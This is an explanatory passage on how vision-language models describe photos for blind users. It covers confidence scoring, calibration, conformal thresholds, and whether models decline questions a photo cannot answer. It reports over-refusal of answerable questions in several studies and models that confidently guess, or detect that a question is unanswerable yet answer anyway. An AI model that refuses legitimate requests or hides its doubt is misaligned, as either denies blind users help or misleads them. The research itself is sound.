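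A popular compromise is to describe what is visible and leave the conclusion to the listener. In the earlier research, 24 of 25 screen reader users thought AI descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance, such as hairstyle and clothing, without presuming identity. This gives blind people information closer to what sighted people get. The developer still influences the listener's conclusion, because a sighted person picks up dozens of small cues and a description mentions two or three. If it says only "person" and "red nail polish", the nail polish will carry far more weight than it would in the photo.

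An accurate, uncontroversial detail can still be the wrong thing to mention. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair, which software can recognise reliably. It is central to some photos, but in others mentioning it draws attention to a disability that has nothing to do with the picture. A description can also leave out what matters. When an artist ran Facebook's software on a photo of President Kennedy in Dallas, moments before his assassination, it returned "Ten people, car," which was presumably correct. A confidence score can't help with either problem because it measures only whether a detail is right.

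The user needs to know why a description is missing, because the reason affects what she should do next. If the system's confidence is low, she can take a better photo or try another app, but if the developer has ruled a subject out, a better photo will never help, and she may waste several minutes finding that out. "I can't make out the person's face" and "I don't describe people's gender, but I can describe their clothes" are both short enough to say aloud. Someone who heard "two people, smiling" from Facebook's list of tags couldn't tell whether the system had detected nothing else, had detected more with low confidence, or had been barred from describing the rest.

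## Whether a model's confidence predicts its errors

A threshold, a graded hedge and an automatic second opinion all rely on the confidence score being lower when the description is wrong. Tests on vision-language models since 2025 show that the better scoring methods tend to give wrong descriptions lower scores. But every method tested still gives some wrong descriptions high scores, and the methods can fail badly on dark or hazy photos.

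### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated confidence score matches accuracy, as described earlier. A score ranks well if correct descriptions usually score higher than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, define for vision-language models as follows. Sort the answers into groups by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

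ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average score|

In the earlier example of ten graded descriptions, the right ones scored 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.62, and the wrong ones 0.98, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25. Three groups are enough for so few:

| Score | Descriptions | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 2 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.065 |
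| 0.50–0.75 | 3 | 0.623 | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.087 |
| Above 0.75 | 5 | 0.906 | 0.800 | 0.106 | 0.053 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of about 0.21, which is poor.

To measure ranking, researchers mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The ten descriptions form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong, and the right one scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76.

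A threshold can work with good ranking alone. If the system halved all ten scores, a threshold of 0.30 would keep the same seven descriptions that 0.60 kept before, with the same two errors, because the order wouldn't change. But a percentage read aloud needs to be calibrated. With the halved scores, the system would introduce the top five descriptions with figures between 40% and 49%, although four of the five are right.

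A developer can repair calibration by grading a sample of answers and replacing each confidence score with the measured accuracy of answers with similar scores. If 80% of the answers in the top-scoring group are correct, for example, every answer in that group gets a score of 80%. This doesn't improve the ranking, because a wrong description that originally scored 0.98 stays in the top group with the correct ones.

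A score can also have a low ECE without separating correct descriptions from wrong ones. A system that gave all ten descriptions a score of 0.50, for example, would have an ECE of zero. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen scores on twelve open models. After recalibration, every score had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, no better than giving the average error rate every time. Their AUROCs still ranged from 0.59 to 0.74, so anyone choosing a score for a threshold should look at ranking first.

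### Where the scores come from

The cheapest score uses **word probabilities**. A language model writes by giving every possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability and choosing among them. Say that the five words of "Strength is eight mg daily" had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.55, 0.99 and 0.99. There are several ways to combine them:

- Multiplying them gives 0.52, but this punishes length. Fifty words at 0.98 each would score only 0.36.
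- Taking the fifth root of that product, which corrects for length, gives 0.88 and mostly hides the doubtful number.
- Taking the lowest gives 0.55, which reflects the doubt about the number.

In all three cases, the probabilities depend on the wording as well as the facts. "Soda" and "fizzy drink" split the probability between them even when both are right. The rest of a sentence can also make a word likely whatever the photo shows. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly answered "The man is looking up", where few continuations were left by the last word.

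A model's temperature setting also affects how well its confidence predicts its errors. Developers often use a low temperature, which makes the model stick to the most likely word and pushes nearly all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Seifi and colleagues measured how spread out the model's probabilities were at the most uncertain word. On short answers, this measure predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.62 at the low temperature and 0.75 when they ran the model again at a higher one.

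The better of the claim filters described earlier scored each claim by how likely the model was to call it true. Seifi and colleagues applied this self-check to whole answers and found that it worked better in larger models, with AUROC rising from 0.66 for the smallest to 0.75 for the largest.

A **separately trained classifier** learns from graded answers which ones tend to be wrong, as in Microsoft's 2016 captioner. Newer classifiers use the vision-language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) designed one to detect answers that a model would have given without the image. During training, they ran each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black one, and penalised the classifier if a correct answer didn't score clearly higher with the real image. They trained it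 on 20,000 questions about everyday photos and tested it on about 30,500 others, including questions about medical images and financial charts. The ECE averaged 0.07 and the AUROC 0.79 across five open models.

Classifiers need many graded answers to train on. Mushtaq and colleagues' own classifier needed about 2,000 to match a simple word-probability score and about 6,000 to beat the other trained classifiers. It also did worse as they mixed in more questions from a collection it hadn't trained on.

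**Agreement among repeated samples** is the idea behind comparing nine descriptions, turned into a number. The best-known version is semantic entropy:

1. The system asks the model the same question several times, typically ten, with some randomness.
2. Another model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other.
3. The system calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups: entropy = −Σ share × log₂(share).

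If all ten answers give the strength as 8 mg, the entropy is 0. If six give 8 mg and four give 6 mg, it is 0.97, and if all ten differ, it is 3.32. High entropy means low confidence. This version counts answers, while some others weight them by their probability. But a model that misreads the label the same way every time has an entropy of 0, the same as one that reads it correctly. Seifi and colleagues found that ten answers to a multiple-choice question fell into only about two groups on average. Sampling also required eleven runs of the model for each answer instead of one.

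The last option is **stated confidence**, where the developer asks the model how sure it is. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows models their own answers and asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100, but between 4% and 11% of the replies contain no number. In Seifi and colleagues' tests, 80.7% of the usable replies gave the maximum score whether the answer was right or wrong, so a threshold can do little to separate the two.

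Some commercial models have done better. Xuan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.32 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on a set of difficult questions about images, but only 0.05 for o3, another OpenAI model from 2025, which could use images in its reasoning. o3's ECE was higher, at 0.24, on one set of visual maths problems. Newer models have replaced both. These figures also measure calibration, so they don't show how well o3's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

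Models may not base these numbers on the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the visual analysis that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, had written before rating its confidence in that analysis. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the confidence rating barely changed. It changed even less often in a version of the model trained for better calibration.

### When the developer gets only text

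Many description apps run on a commercial model that the app's developer can't open up. If the model returns nothing but text, the choice narrows:

| Score | What the developer needs | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, including the self-check | The probability of each word | No |
| Trained classifier | Graded answers and, usually, hidden states | Only in a weaker form |
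| Agreement among samples | Several runs and a way to compare meanings | Yes |
| Stated confidence | An extra line in the prompt or an extra question | Yes |

How well a classifier predicts errors depends on what it can use besides the text. Mushtaq and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.59 when given only the question and the answer, and 0.84 when also given the model's word probabilities and hidden states. A developer could also give a classifier the photo, which should help.

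Not all commercial models provide word probabilities. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) used those from GPT-4o, the model behind several of the products and studies described earlier. They had an AUROC of 0.91 and an ECE of 0.08 on one set of test questions, but 0.74 and 0.28 on another, so a developer can't assume that a score will work as well in an app as it did in a published test. Google's Gemini models don't provide word probabilities, according to *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An app built on Gemini would have to use sampling or stated confidence. Sampling is usually better, though it is slower and costs more.

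### Scores on blind people's own photos

Few studies test confidence scores on photos taken by blind people. Mushtaq and colleagues did, using VizWiz questions and four open models from around 2023. They counted an answer as right if it matched at least one of the crowdworkers' answers. These are the ranges of AUROC across the four models:

| Score | AUROC on VizWiz |
|---|---|
| Word probabilities, corrected for length | 0.72–0.78 |
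| Self-check | 0.63–0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64–0.71 |
| Their trained classifier | 0.87–0.89 |

The classifier's lead is large, but unlike the other scores, it had the advantage of training on other VizWiz photos. A classifier can also do well by recognising the many VizWiz questions that are unanswerable. That skill is useful, but it differs from noticing when a detail could be misread, such as a 6 that looks like an 8.

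Even with this classifier, the models had to withhold most of their answers to keep the error rate down. When 20% of the answers given were allowed to be wrong, the models answered between 20% and 41% of questions, depending on the model. When the limit was 10%, they answered between 9% and 20%. More accurate models would answer more questions at the same error rate, so a current app would probably answer a larger share.

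Wang and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 572 VizWiz questions. Experts had picked 150 with a clear photo and a clear question, 150 with a flawed photo, 150 with a vague or otherwise flawed question, and 122 where the photo and question didn't match, usually because it was unclear which object the person meant. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy separated flawed photos from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for flawed questions and 0.75 for mismatches.

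These numbers measure how well the scores identify difficult questions, which a model may still answer correctly, so they don't directly show how well the scores predict errors. Wang and colleagues also found that, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer length identified flawed photos better than semantic entropy did (0.78 against 0.67). Once they controlled for length, the best sampling score fell to 0.51, about chance. The model had declined to answer 46% of the questions with flawed photos, and refusals differ in length from answers. Much of what the scores detected was therefore the model's refusals, which the user would have heard anyway.

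To test the link with errors more directly, researchers altered computer-generated scenes, or the questions about them, until some correct answers became wrong. The rise in the scores after the alterations separated the answers that became wrong from the rest with a median AUROC of only 0.60. The score after the alteration did somewhat better on its own, at 0.69.

### Dark and hazy photos

A model's confidence should fall as a photo gets worse. Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested this in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* by adding simulated fog to 1,000 everyday photos. They drew a red box around one object in each photo and asked five small open models to choose its name from four options. The fog thickened in eight steps, from a visibility of 250 metres to just under 2 metres. In the thickest fog, accuracy fell to chance, about one in four, but four of the five models still had average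 confidence between 0.68 and 0.84 when measured by word probability, and between 0.61 and 1.00 when the models stated it themselves. The fifth had low confidence even on clear photos. The red box stayed visible throughout, so the models always had something to answer about.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on photos with six common faults. At best, word probabilities identified errors almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), while stated confidence was close to useless. But when the photos were far too dark, accuracy collapsed and neither score reflected the drop. This is a serious gap because a blind person may not know that the light is off. The study recommends a separate check of image quality before the model answers, which needs no confidence score and could also identify what the user needs to fix.

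### Why a paragraph is harder to score than a label

Software that picks one label from a fixed list gives each label a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If "horse" gets 0.6, the other labels share the remaining 0.4. A model that writes a paragraph has no fixed list of paragraphs to choose from. It could have phrased the same facts in many ways, most of the words are there for grammar, and the paragraph may contain nineteen true claims and one false one.

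Seifi and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They averaged the AUROC of each score over their twelve models:

| Score | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities (most uncertain word) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Self-check | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Word probabilities are nearly the best score for short answers but almost useless for long ones, where uncertainty about a word may only reflect style. The agreement score in the table refines semantic entropy by giving partial credit to answers with similar meanings. Ordinary semantic entropy works poorly when the answers scatter over many groups.

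They also calculated the highest coverage that any score could achieve. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the system could give all the right answers and then add wrong ones until it reached the allowed error rate. If a is the share of answers that are right and r is the allowed error rate, the highest possible coverage is a ÷ (1 − r). For long answers, 55.6% were right, so at an error rate of 20% the limit was 0.556 ÷ 0.8, or about 70%, while the best score reached 36%.

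One solution is to score the parts of a description separately. *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (Shalev, Shalev and Keshet, 2022) found that when older captioning models described pictures unlike those in their training data, probability fell mostly for the nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are the words a listener would most want the system to check.

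Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, used this kind of word-level score to choose between captions. Their system worked as follows:

1. A captioning model wrote several candidate captions and ranked them by overall probability.
2. A small trained classifier scored each object that a caption mentioned, using the image and the words before and after it.
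3. If any object scored below the threshold, the system rejected the caption and tried the next.
4. If every caption failed, it used the original one. (The researchers note that it could have abstained instead.)

The researchers chose a target, such as 99% of accepted objects being correct, then used graded captions to find the confidence threshold that met it while keeping as many correct objects as possible. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 2.0% to 1.4%.

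To get training data, the researchers gave the captioning model the start of a human caption, such as "a dog", and counted its next word as right if any human caption continued the same way. This took little work but was crude, since "resting" would count as wrong if people had written only "sleeping" and "laying". The system also checked only objects from a fixed list, so it would have accepted a caption with the wrong number on a medicine bottle.

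Scoring whole claims avoids that limit. Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared several claim scores on the same descriptions. For LLaVA-1.5, the self-check separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82, while the average probability of a claim's words had an AUROC of 0.61. On scanned invoices, the word probabilities scored 0.49, no better than chance. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the self-check was still the best score, but its AUROC was only 0.70. A better model's remaining errors may be rarer but also harder to detect, which would help explain why filtering that model removed so many true claims.

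### The alligator on the golf course

The ten captions in MacLeod and colleagues' experiment scored 5%, 10%, 23%, 25%, 52%, 80%, 94%, 98%, 99% and 99%. The alligator photo's caption, "a horse standing on top of a lush green field", scored 98%. A threshold of 50% would have removed the lowest four, all of which were wrong, including one that described a pair of otters as a bear. A threshold of 95% would also have removed a caption that described basil as broccoli, along with two broadly correct ones, but it would have kept the horse caption. Only a threshold above 98% would have removed that caption, and it would have left two of the ten, one of which misleadingly described a cardboard Donald Trump as a dinner guest.

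These scores look good by the usual measure, AUROC. If the Trump caption counts as right, the AUROC is 0.83, higher than most in this section, but the researchers chose the captions to include extremes, so the figure doesn't show how the service performed in general. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong caption, in which the right caption has the higher score. One terrible error near the top puts only a few pairs in the wrong order, even though the listener is told that the horse caption is 98% certain.

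The error may have come from both what the software detected and what it expected. It correctly detected grass and an animal, and an animal on grass is far more often a horse than an alligator. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,000 answers from a much newer model. Its high-confidence errors came mainly from detecting something that wasn't there or misperceiving something that was. Most of the other high-confidence errors came from relying on expectations instead of the image.

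Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this kind of error, because the score does not reflect it. The evidence has to come from another source, in this case the tweet, which reported that a massive gator had interrupted a round of golf.

### Turning a score into a bound on errors

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a set limit, even if the scores are badly calibrated. It needs a held-out set, meaning graded examples not used to build the model or the score.

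Li and colleagues' claim filter, described earlier, used 400 graded images, each with a lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. The filter ordered these thresholds from lowest to highest and used the 361st. A new image also has such a threshold, but it is unknown. If the image comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. The chance that the 361st threshold is high enough for the new image is therefore at least 361 ÷ 401, or just over 90%, whereas the same calculation for the 360th gives just under 90%.

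The bound would hold even with a useless score, but the filter would have to delete nearly everything to meet it.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues instead limit the average share of false claims among those that remain. They try each possible threshold on their 400 graded descriptions and add a margin for luck:

margin = √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of graded descriptions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With n = 400 and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.054, so a threshold meets a 10% target only if false claims average no more than 4.6% in the graded set. But the method tries up to 20,000 thresholds, and some could pass by luck. After correcting for this, the researchers can guarantee only that false claims average no more than 17%. In their tests of the filter, false claims averaged between 0.3% and 7.5%, counting empty descriptions as free of errors.

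The weak point is the requirement that new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. The researchers tested their filters on images that met this requirement. If misread labels in blind users' blurred photos get high scores, as wrong answers did in the simulated fog, these photos would need higher thresholds than almost any image in a graded set of clear stock photos. They would no longer be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of images by required threshold, so the 90% figure would no longer follow.

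The bound also limits only the average error rate. Someone whose hands shake, so their photos are often blurred, can get far more wrong descriptions than the target allows even when the bound holds overall.

A developer could reduce both problems by grading photos that blind users have agreed to share, and by setting separate thresholds for blurred photos or medicine labels. The developer may not need many photos. In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' tests, the share of descriptions that the filter emptied dropped sharply as the graded set grew from 100 images to 200, then levelled off. Careful grading matters more than the number of photos. When they flipped 5% of the grades at random, the filter became stricter and emptied more than half of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, up from a quarter. The developer would also have to reset the threshold whenever the model changed, which is difficult if a commercial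 supplier updates it without notice.

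## Whether models decline when a photo cannot answer the question

A confidence score helps catch answers that may be wrong, but some photos don't contain the answer at all. If a product's label faces away from the camera, the model should report that instead of guessing. Many apps rely on the model to detect the problem and mention it in its reply. In tests since 2024, most models have usually answered anyway. Some newer models can detect that a photo lacks the answer when asked directly, but they seldom mention it otherwise. Developers can make models decline more often, but the models then also decline questions they would have answered correctly.

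### Six early models and 600 questions

Huh and colleagues ran the main early test on blind people's own questions. They put 600 VizWiz questions to six models. Crowdworkers had marked 230 (38%) of these questions as unanswerable. GPT-4 then labelled each sentence of the replies by its purpose, and a reply counted as abstaining if it contained even one sentence stating that the model couldn't answer.

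Each model answered once without special instructions and once after being told to check whether the question was unanswerable, for example because of blur, and to decline if so. The arrows show the change:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Refusals that were correct | All questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% → 88% | 66% → 60% | 47% → 56% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% → 84% | 70% → 64% | 23% → 50% |
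| BLIP-2 | 16% → 73% | 54% → 59% | 11% → 47% |
| Gemini | 14% → 51% | 78% → 65% | 7% → 30% |
| LLaVA | 14% → 74% | 80% → 70% | 7% → 41% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% → 72% | 63% → 53% | 6% → 52% |

GPT-4V caught more unanswerable questions than the other models, but it declined 47% of all questions, though only 38% were unanswerable. A third of its refusals were mistaken, so it declined about a quarter of the answerable questions.

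Gemini had the opposite problem, and the instruction only partly fixed it. Its correct refusals rose from about 32 to 117, but its mistaken ones also rose, from about 9 to 63. Two other prompting methods did not help.

A program that never declined would have made the right choice 62% of the time, because 62% of the questions were answerable. Without the instruction, Gemini made the right choice 66% of the time and GPT-4V 77%. The best result with the instruction was LLaVA's 78%.

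GPT-4V's 82% calls for some caution because Huh and colleagues give different figures elsewhere in the paper. There, they report that it admitted failure on 59% of the unanswerable questions and 38% of the answerable ones. The overall refusal rate is almost the same, but these figures make GPT-4V look much worse at choosing when to refuse.

The one-sentence rule also counted hedged guesses, such as the possible jar of pasta sauce mentioned earlier, as refusals. GPT-4V offered an answer in 64% of its replies to unanswerable questions, so some replies must have admitted failure and still given the user a guess. At least 23% of the replies did both if 59% admitted failure, and at least 46% did if the higher figure is used.

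GPT-4V's replies to unanswerable questions included an explanation 84% of the time and a suggestion, such as how to take a better photo, 63% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 11% and 7%.

All six models are now obsolete, but the test still shows how hard it is to measure abstention, starting with deciding which questions cannot be answered from the photo.

### Experts disagree with the labels

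Huh and colleagues also hired 20 people with experience of describing images for blind people. These experts spent nearly four minutes on each question, and they often disagreed with the crowdworkers:

| Crowdworkers' label | Experts answered | Experts declined |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable (370) | 309 | 61 |
| Unanswerable (230) | 99 | 131 |

The two groups agreed on 440 of the 600 questions, or 73%. The paper's text gives 52%, which doesn't fit these counts, but its results for the experts match 73%. If the experts had declined the same number of questions at random, they would have agreed with the crowdworkers about 54% of the time.

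The disagreements often had simple causes. In some cases, some crowdworkers had answered the question but the majority had called it unanswerable. In others, the experts declined because they didn't recognise an object that the crowdworkers knew.

When the experts were scored the same way as the models, they identified only 57% of the unanswerable questions, and 68% of their refusals were correct. By these labels, professional describers were worse at abstaining than GPT-4V, at least on its better set of figures. This is more likely because many questions are borderline than because GPT-4V had better judgement, so a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

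The disagreement also matters to the person who took the photo. The experts answered 43% of the questions that the crowdworkers had marked as unanswerable. Some of those answers may have been wrong, but an AI model's refusal doesn't prove that a patient sighted person couldn't help.

### Photos that people can read and models cannot

A person can sometimes read a photo that a model can't. The model should decline either way, but it may not be able to tell the user whether a sighted helper could read the photo.

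Garg and colleagues, who presented their product photos at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, included only photos that people could read. At least three of five crowdworkers had been able to describe each one. The researchers then identified every product themselves, searching online when necessary, and dropped any photo they were still unsure about.

GPT-4.1's descriptions of 284 of the 1,130 flawed photos were wrong or left out a required detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct on 95.7% of the clean photos and 71.7% of the flawed ones, while the two open models, Llama and Molmo, were correct on fewer than half of the flawed ones. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a can of kidney beans in a blurred photo, but Gemini described it as sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili.

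The study measured accuracy, not abstention, and its prompt told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged them to guess. But its results show a problem with using human judgement to decide when a model should decline. If GPT-4.1 had declined all 284 photos it got wrong, a test like Huh and colleagues' would have counted every refusal as a mistake, because people could read the photos. Yet a user loses something from a refusal only if the model would otherwise have given her a correct and useful answer.

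When a photo cannot fully answer a question, a model can often still give the user part of the answer. One photo showed a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with most of the brand name outside the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper and the other three models called it Pepsi, but all four correctly described a twelve-pack of a "zero" drink. Garg and colleagues recommend withholding only the doubtful details in such cases. Here, the models could have described a twelve-pack of zero-sugar drinks and said that the brand name was cut off.

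They also suggest repairing photos before the model describes them, for instance by having software fill in the missing part in several ways. This might restore a familiar logo, but it could only invent the missing digits on a medicine label.

### Questions about things the camera missed

A blind person may ask about something that isn't in the picture, because she can't see that the camera missed it. Karamolegkou and colleagues included such questions in their tests of twelve open models, mostly from 2024. They had based the tests on their survey, mentioned earlier, in which people complained most about AI's inaccuracy and often said they struggled to check whether the information was correct. The 9% who wouldn't use AI for visual help gave accuracy and reliability among their reasons.

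Seven of the models could handle video. The researchers wrote 882 questions about 98 videos filmed by blind people, including some about items that the videos didn't show. Another AI model graded the replies, with partial credit for nearly right answers. The models scored 7.7% to 17.7% on questions about missing items, compared with 56% to 78% on questions about the colour, shape or number of visible objects.

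LLaVA-Video was the best model at describing visible objects but the worst at noticing that something was missing. In one example, the model was asked "What does this parcel say?" and replied "Amazon", although the video didn't show enough to answer the question. That guess is plausible, and a blind person waiting for a delivery would have little reason to doubt it.

Telling the models to express uncertainty when necessary improved some only slightly and led others to express uncertainty about questions they could have answered.

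A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the photo. Karamolegkou and colleagues translated 500 VizWiz questions into 34 languages. One model correctly answered "dog years" when asked in English for the title of a book. When asked the same question in Greek about the same photo, it replied that the question couldn't be answered. A user who got that reply might have kept retaking a photo that the model could already read.

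### Why models guess

As described earlier, Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which encourage models to guess.

The effect is large for photos. Imagine two models taking a test with the same mix as Huh and colleagues' 600 questions. One never declines. The other declines 82% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones, roughly like GPT-4V. Assume that both are right on 70% of the answerable questions they attempt:

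| | Never declines | Often declines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 259 | 192 |
| Wrong answers | 341 | 123 |
| Score if only correct answers count | **43%** | 32% |
| Score if correct refusals also count | 43% | **63%** |

The model that never declines gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the one that does, but it ranks higher under the usual kind of scoring. Its lead would be even larger if the test contained only answerable questions.

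The later training meant to make models helpful may strengthen their habit of answering when a photo doesn't contain enough evidence. He and Chen (2026) suggest in *From Knowing to Abstaining* that this training mostly rewards replies with some content, so models learn to answer regardless. They don't test this hypothesis directly, but it fits their main finding that models often detect a problem with a question and answer it anyway.

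### Detecting the problem and answering anyway

To test this, He and Chen first needed unanswerable questions that models couldn't recognise from superficial clues alone. In one earlier test, researchers had made questions unanswerable by blanking out cells in pictures of tables. A simple classifier could spot these pictures more than 99% of the time without seeing the questions, so a model could do well on that test by learning to recognise blank cells.

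He and Chen had an AI model write questions about ordinary, unedited photos and removed those whose wording hinted at whether the photo could answer them. A second AI model checked the supposedly unanswerable questions against the photos and rejected more than three-quarters of them. A human expert then confirmed 93 of 100 sampled labels. For about half of the unanswerable questions, the relevant detail was too small or too low in resolution, and for 44% it was hidden or otherwise not visible (a question could have more than one problem).

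The final test had 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. Each model received every question in two ways. In one version, it simply had to answer. In the other, it had to say yes or no to whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. Here are the three commercial models and the open model with the best overall results:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when simply answering | Unanswerable questions detected when asked | Answerable questions wrongly rejected when asked |
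|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |

On average, the commercial models declined 16.3% of the unanswerable questions when asked to answer them, but detected 94.9% when asked to identify them. For the eight open models, the averages were 11.4% and 78.0%.

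Part of this gap comes from models being too quick to say "no" when asked whether a question can be answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected nearly every unanswerable question, but it also rejected most of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4 mini is much better evidence of the gap because it was right about 90% of the time on both kinds of question when asked to check, yet it answered 88% of the unanswerable ones when it wasn't asked.

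The models did somewhat better on questions about text and symbols, which matter most for reading labels. When simply answering, Gemini 3.8 Flash declined about 48% of the unanswerable ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 33% and GPT-5.4 mini 29%. These figures are rough because there were only 21 such questions. On counting questions, each model declined fewer than 8%.

The commercial models in this test are smaller and cheaper, and their makers' largest models may behave differently. The photos also don't come from blind people. In Wang and colleagues' test, described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 46% of VizWiz questions with flawed photos. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a model may well detect blur across a whole photo more easily than a single missing detail in a clear one.

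He and Chen also looked for signs of detection inside two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They recorded each model's hidden states just before it began to reply and averaged them separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. They then measured where a new question fell along the line between the two averages:

score = (hidden state − midpoint) · direction ÷ spread

Here the midpoint lies halfway between the averages, the direction points from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, and the spread puts the scores on a common scale. A positive score suggests that the question is answerable. The direction came from the yes-or-no version, but in the 3B model the scores still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.90 when the model was simply answering. The same model declined only 13% of the unanswerable questions.

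This suggests that the information is available inside the model before it starts to guess. It doesn't prove that the model uses the information, since researchers can find patterns in hidden states that have no effect on the reply.

### Training a model to decide first

He and Chen's remedy is to make the model commit itself before it answers. They trained the two Qwen models to reply in three steps:

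1. The model marks the question as answerable or unanswerable.
2. It explains what the image shows or what is missing.
3. It gives an answer or declines, in line with the mark.

The training penalises wrong marks and marks that are right by only a small margin. It also penalises replies that contradict the mark, such as an answer to a question the model has marked as unanswerable. In one version without the penalty for contradictions, the 3B model's reply contradicted its own mark 11% of the time, compared with less than 1% with the full training.

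The training raised the share of unanswerable questions that the 3B model declined from 13% to 86%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions it declined from none to about 13%. When He and Chen used a simpler method, training the model on short answers and short refusals, it still attempted 98% of the answerable questions but declined only 28% of the unanswerable ones.

The gains shrank on tests that other researchers had built in different ways. The 3B model's rate of correctly choosing whether to answer rose only from 53% to 57% on one test and from 51% to 55% on another. The model had probably learned much more about the kinds of missing detail in He and Chen's own questions than about when to decline in general. Their training data included 1,703 VizWiz questions that at least seven of ten crowdworkers had marked as unanswerable, but they didn't test the trained model on blind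 people's photos.

A model can also decline correctly but give the wrong reason. He and Chen tried an older method that detects an unanswerable question, starts the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and lets the model finish the sentence. With the 3B model, this method chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies contained a correct answer or a valid reason for declining, compared with 30% for the untrained model. Someone who is told that a label is too blurred, when her thumb is covering it, will hold the phone steadier and take another photo with her thumb still in the way.

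### Steering the model from inside

Another remedy changes the model's internal activity while it is reading the question, without retraining it. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tested this on LLaVA-1.6, an open model from 2024. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It works like this:

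1. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions, some with no valid answer, and kept the cases where it correctly answered or declined.
2. They looked for features that were more active when it declined, and for others that were more active when it answered.
3. For a new question, they strengthened the top three declining features and weakened the top three answering features before the model began its reply.

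The change to the model's activity is:

new activity = old activity + g × α × (declining features − answering features)

α sets the strength of the push. g ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the declining features are already active, so a question that doesn't activate them should get little or no push.

Hasanov and colleagues compared this with other methods on UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice test. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of answerable questions that the model got right and the share of unanswerable ones that it declined. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so a model can't score well by declining every question.

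| Method | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Threshold on the model's self-check | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | **38.7%** |

Here the instruction made the model decline almost every unanswerable question, but the model also lost five out of six of its correct answers. In Huh and colleagues' test, an instruction had considerably improved an earlier version of LLaVA, so the effect of a prompt seems to depend heavily on its wording, the model and the questions. A developer would have to test each instruction on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

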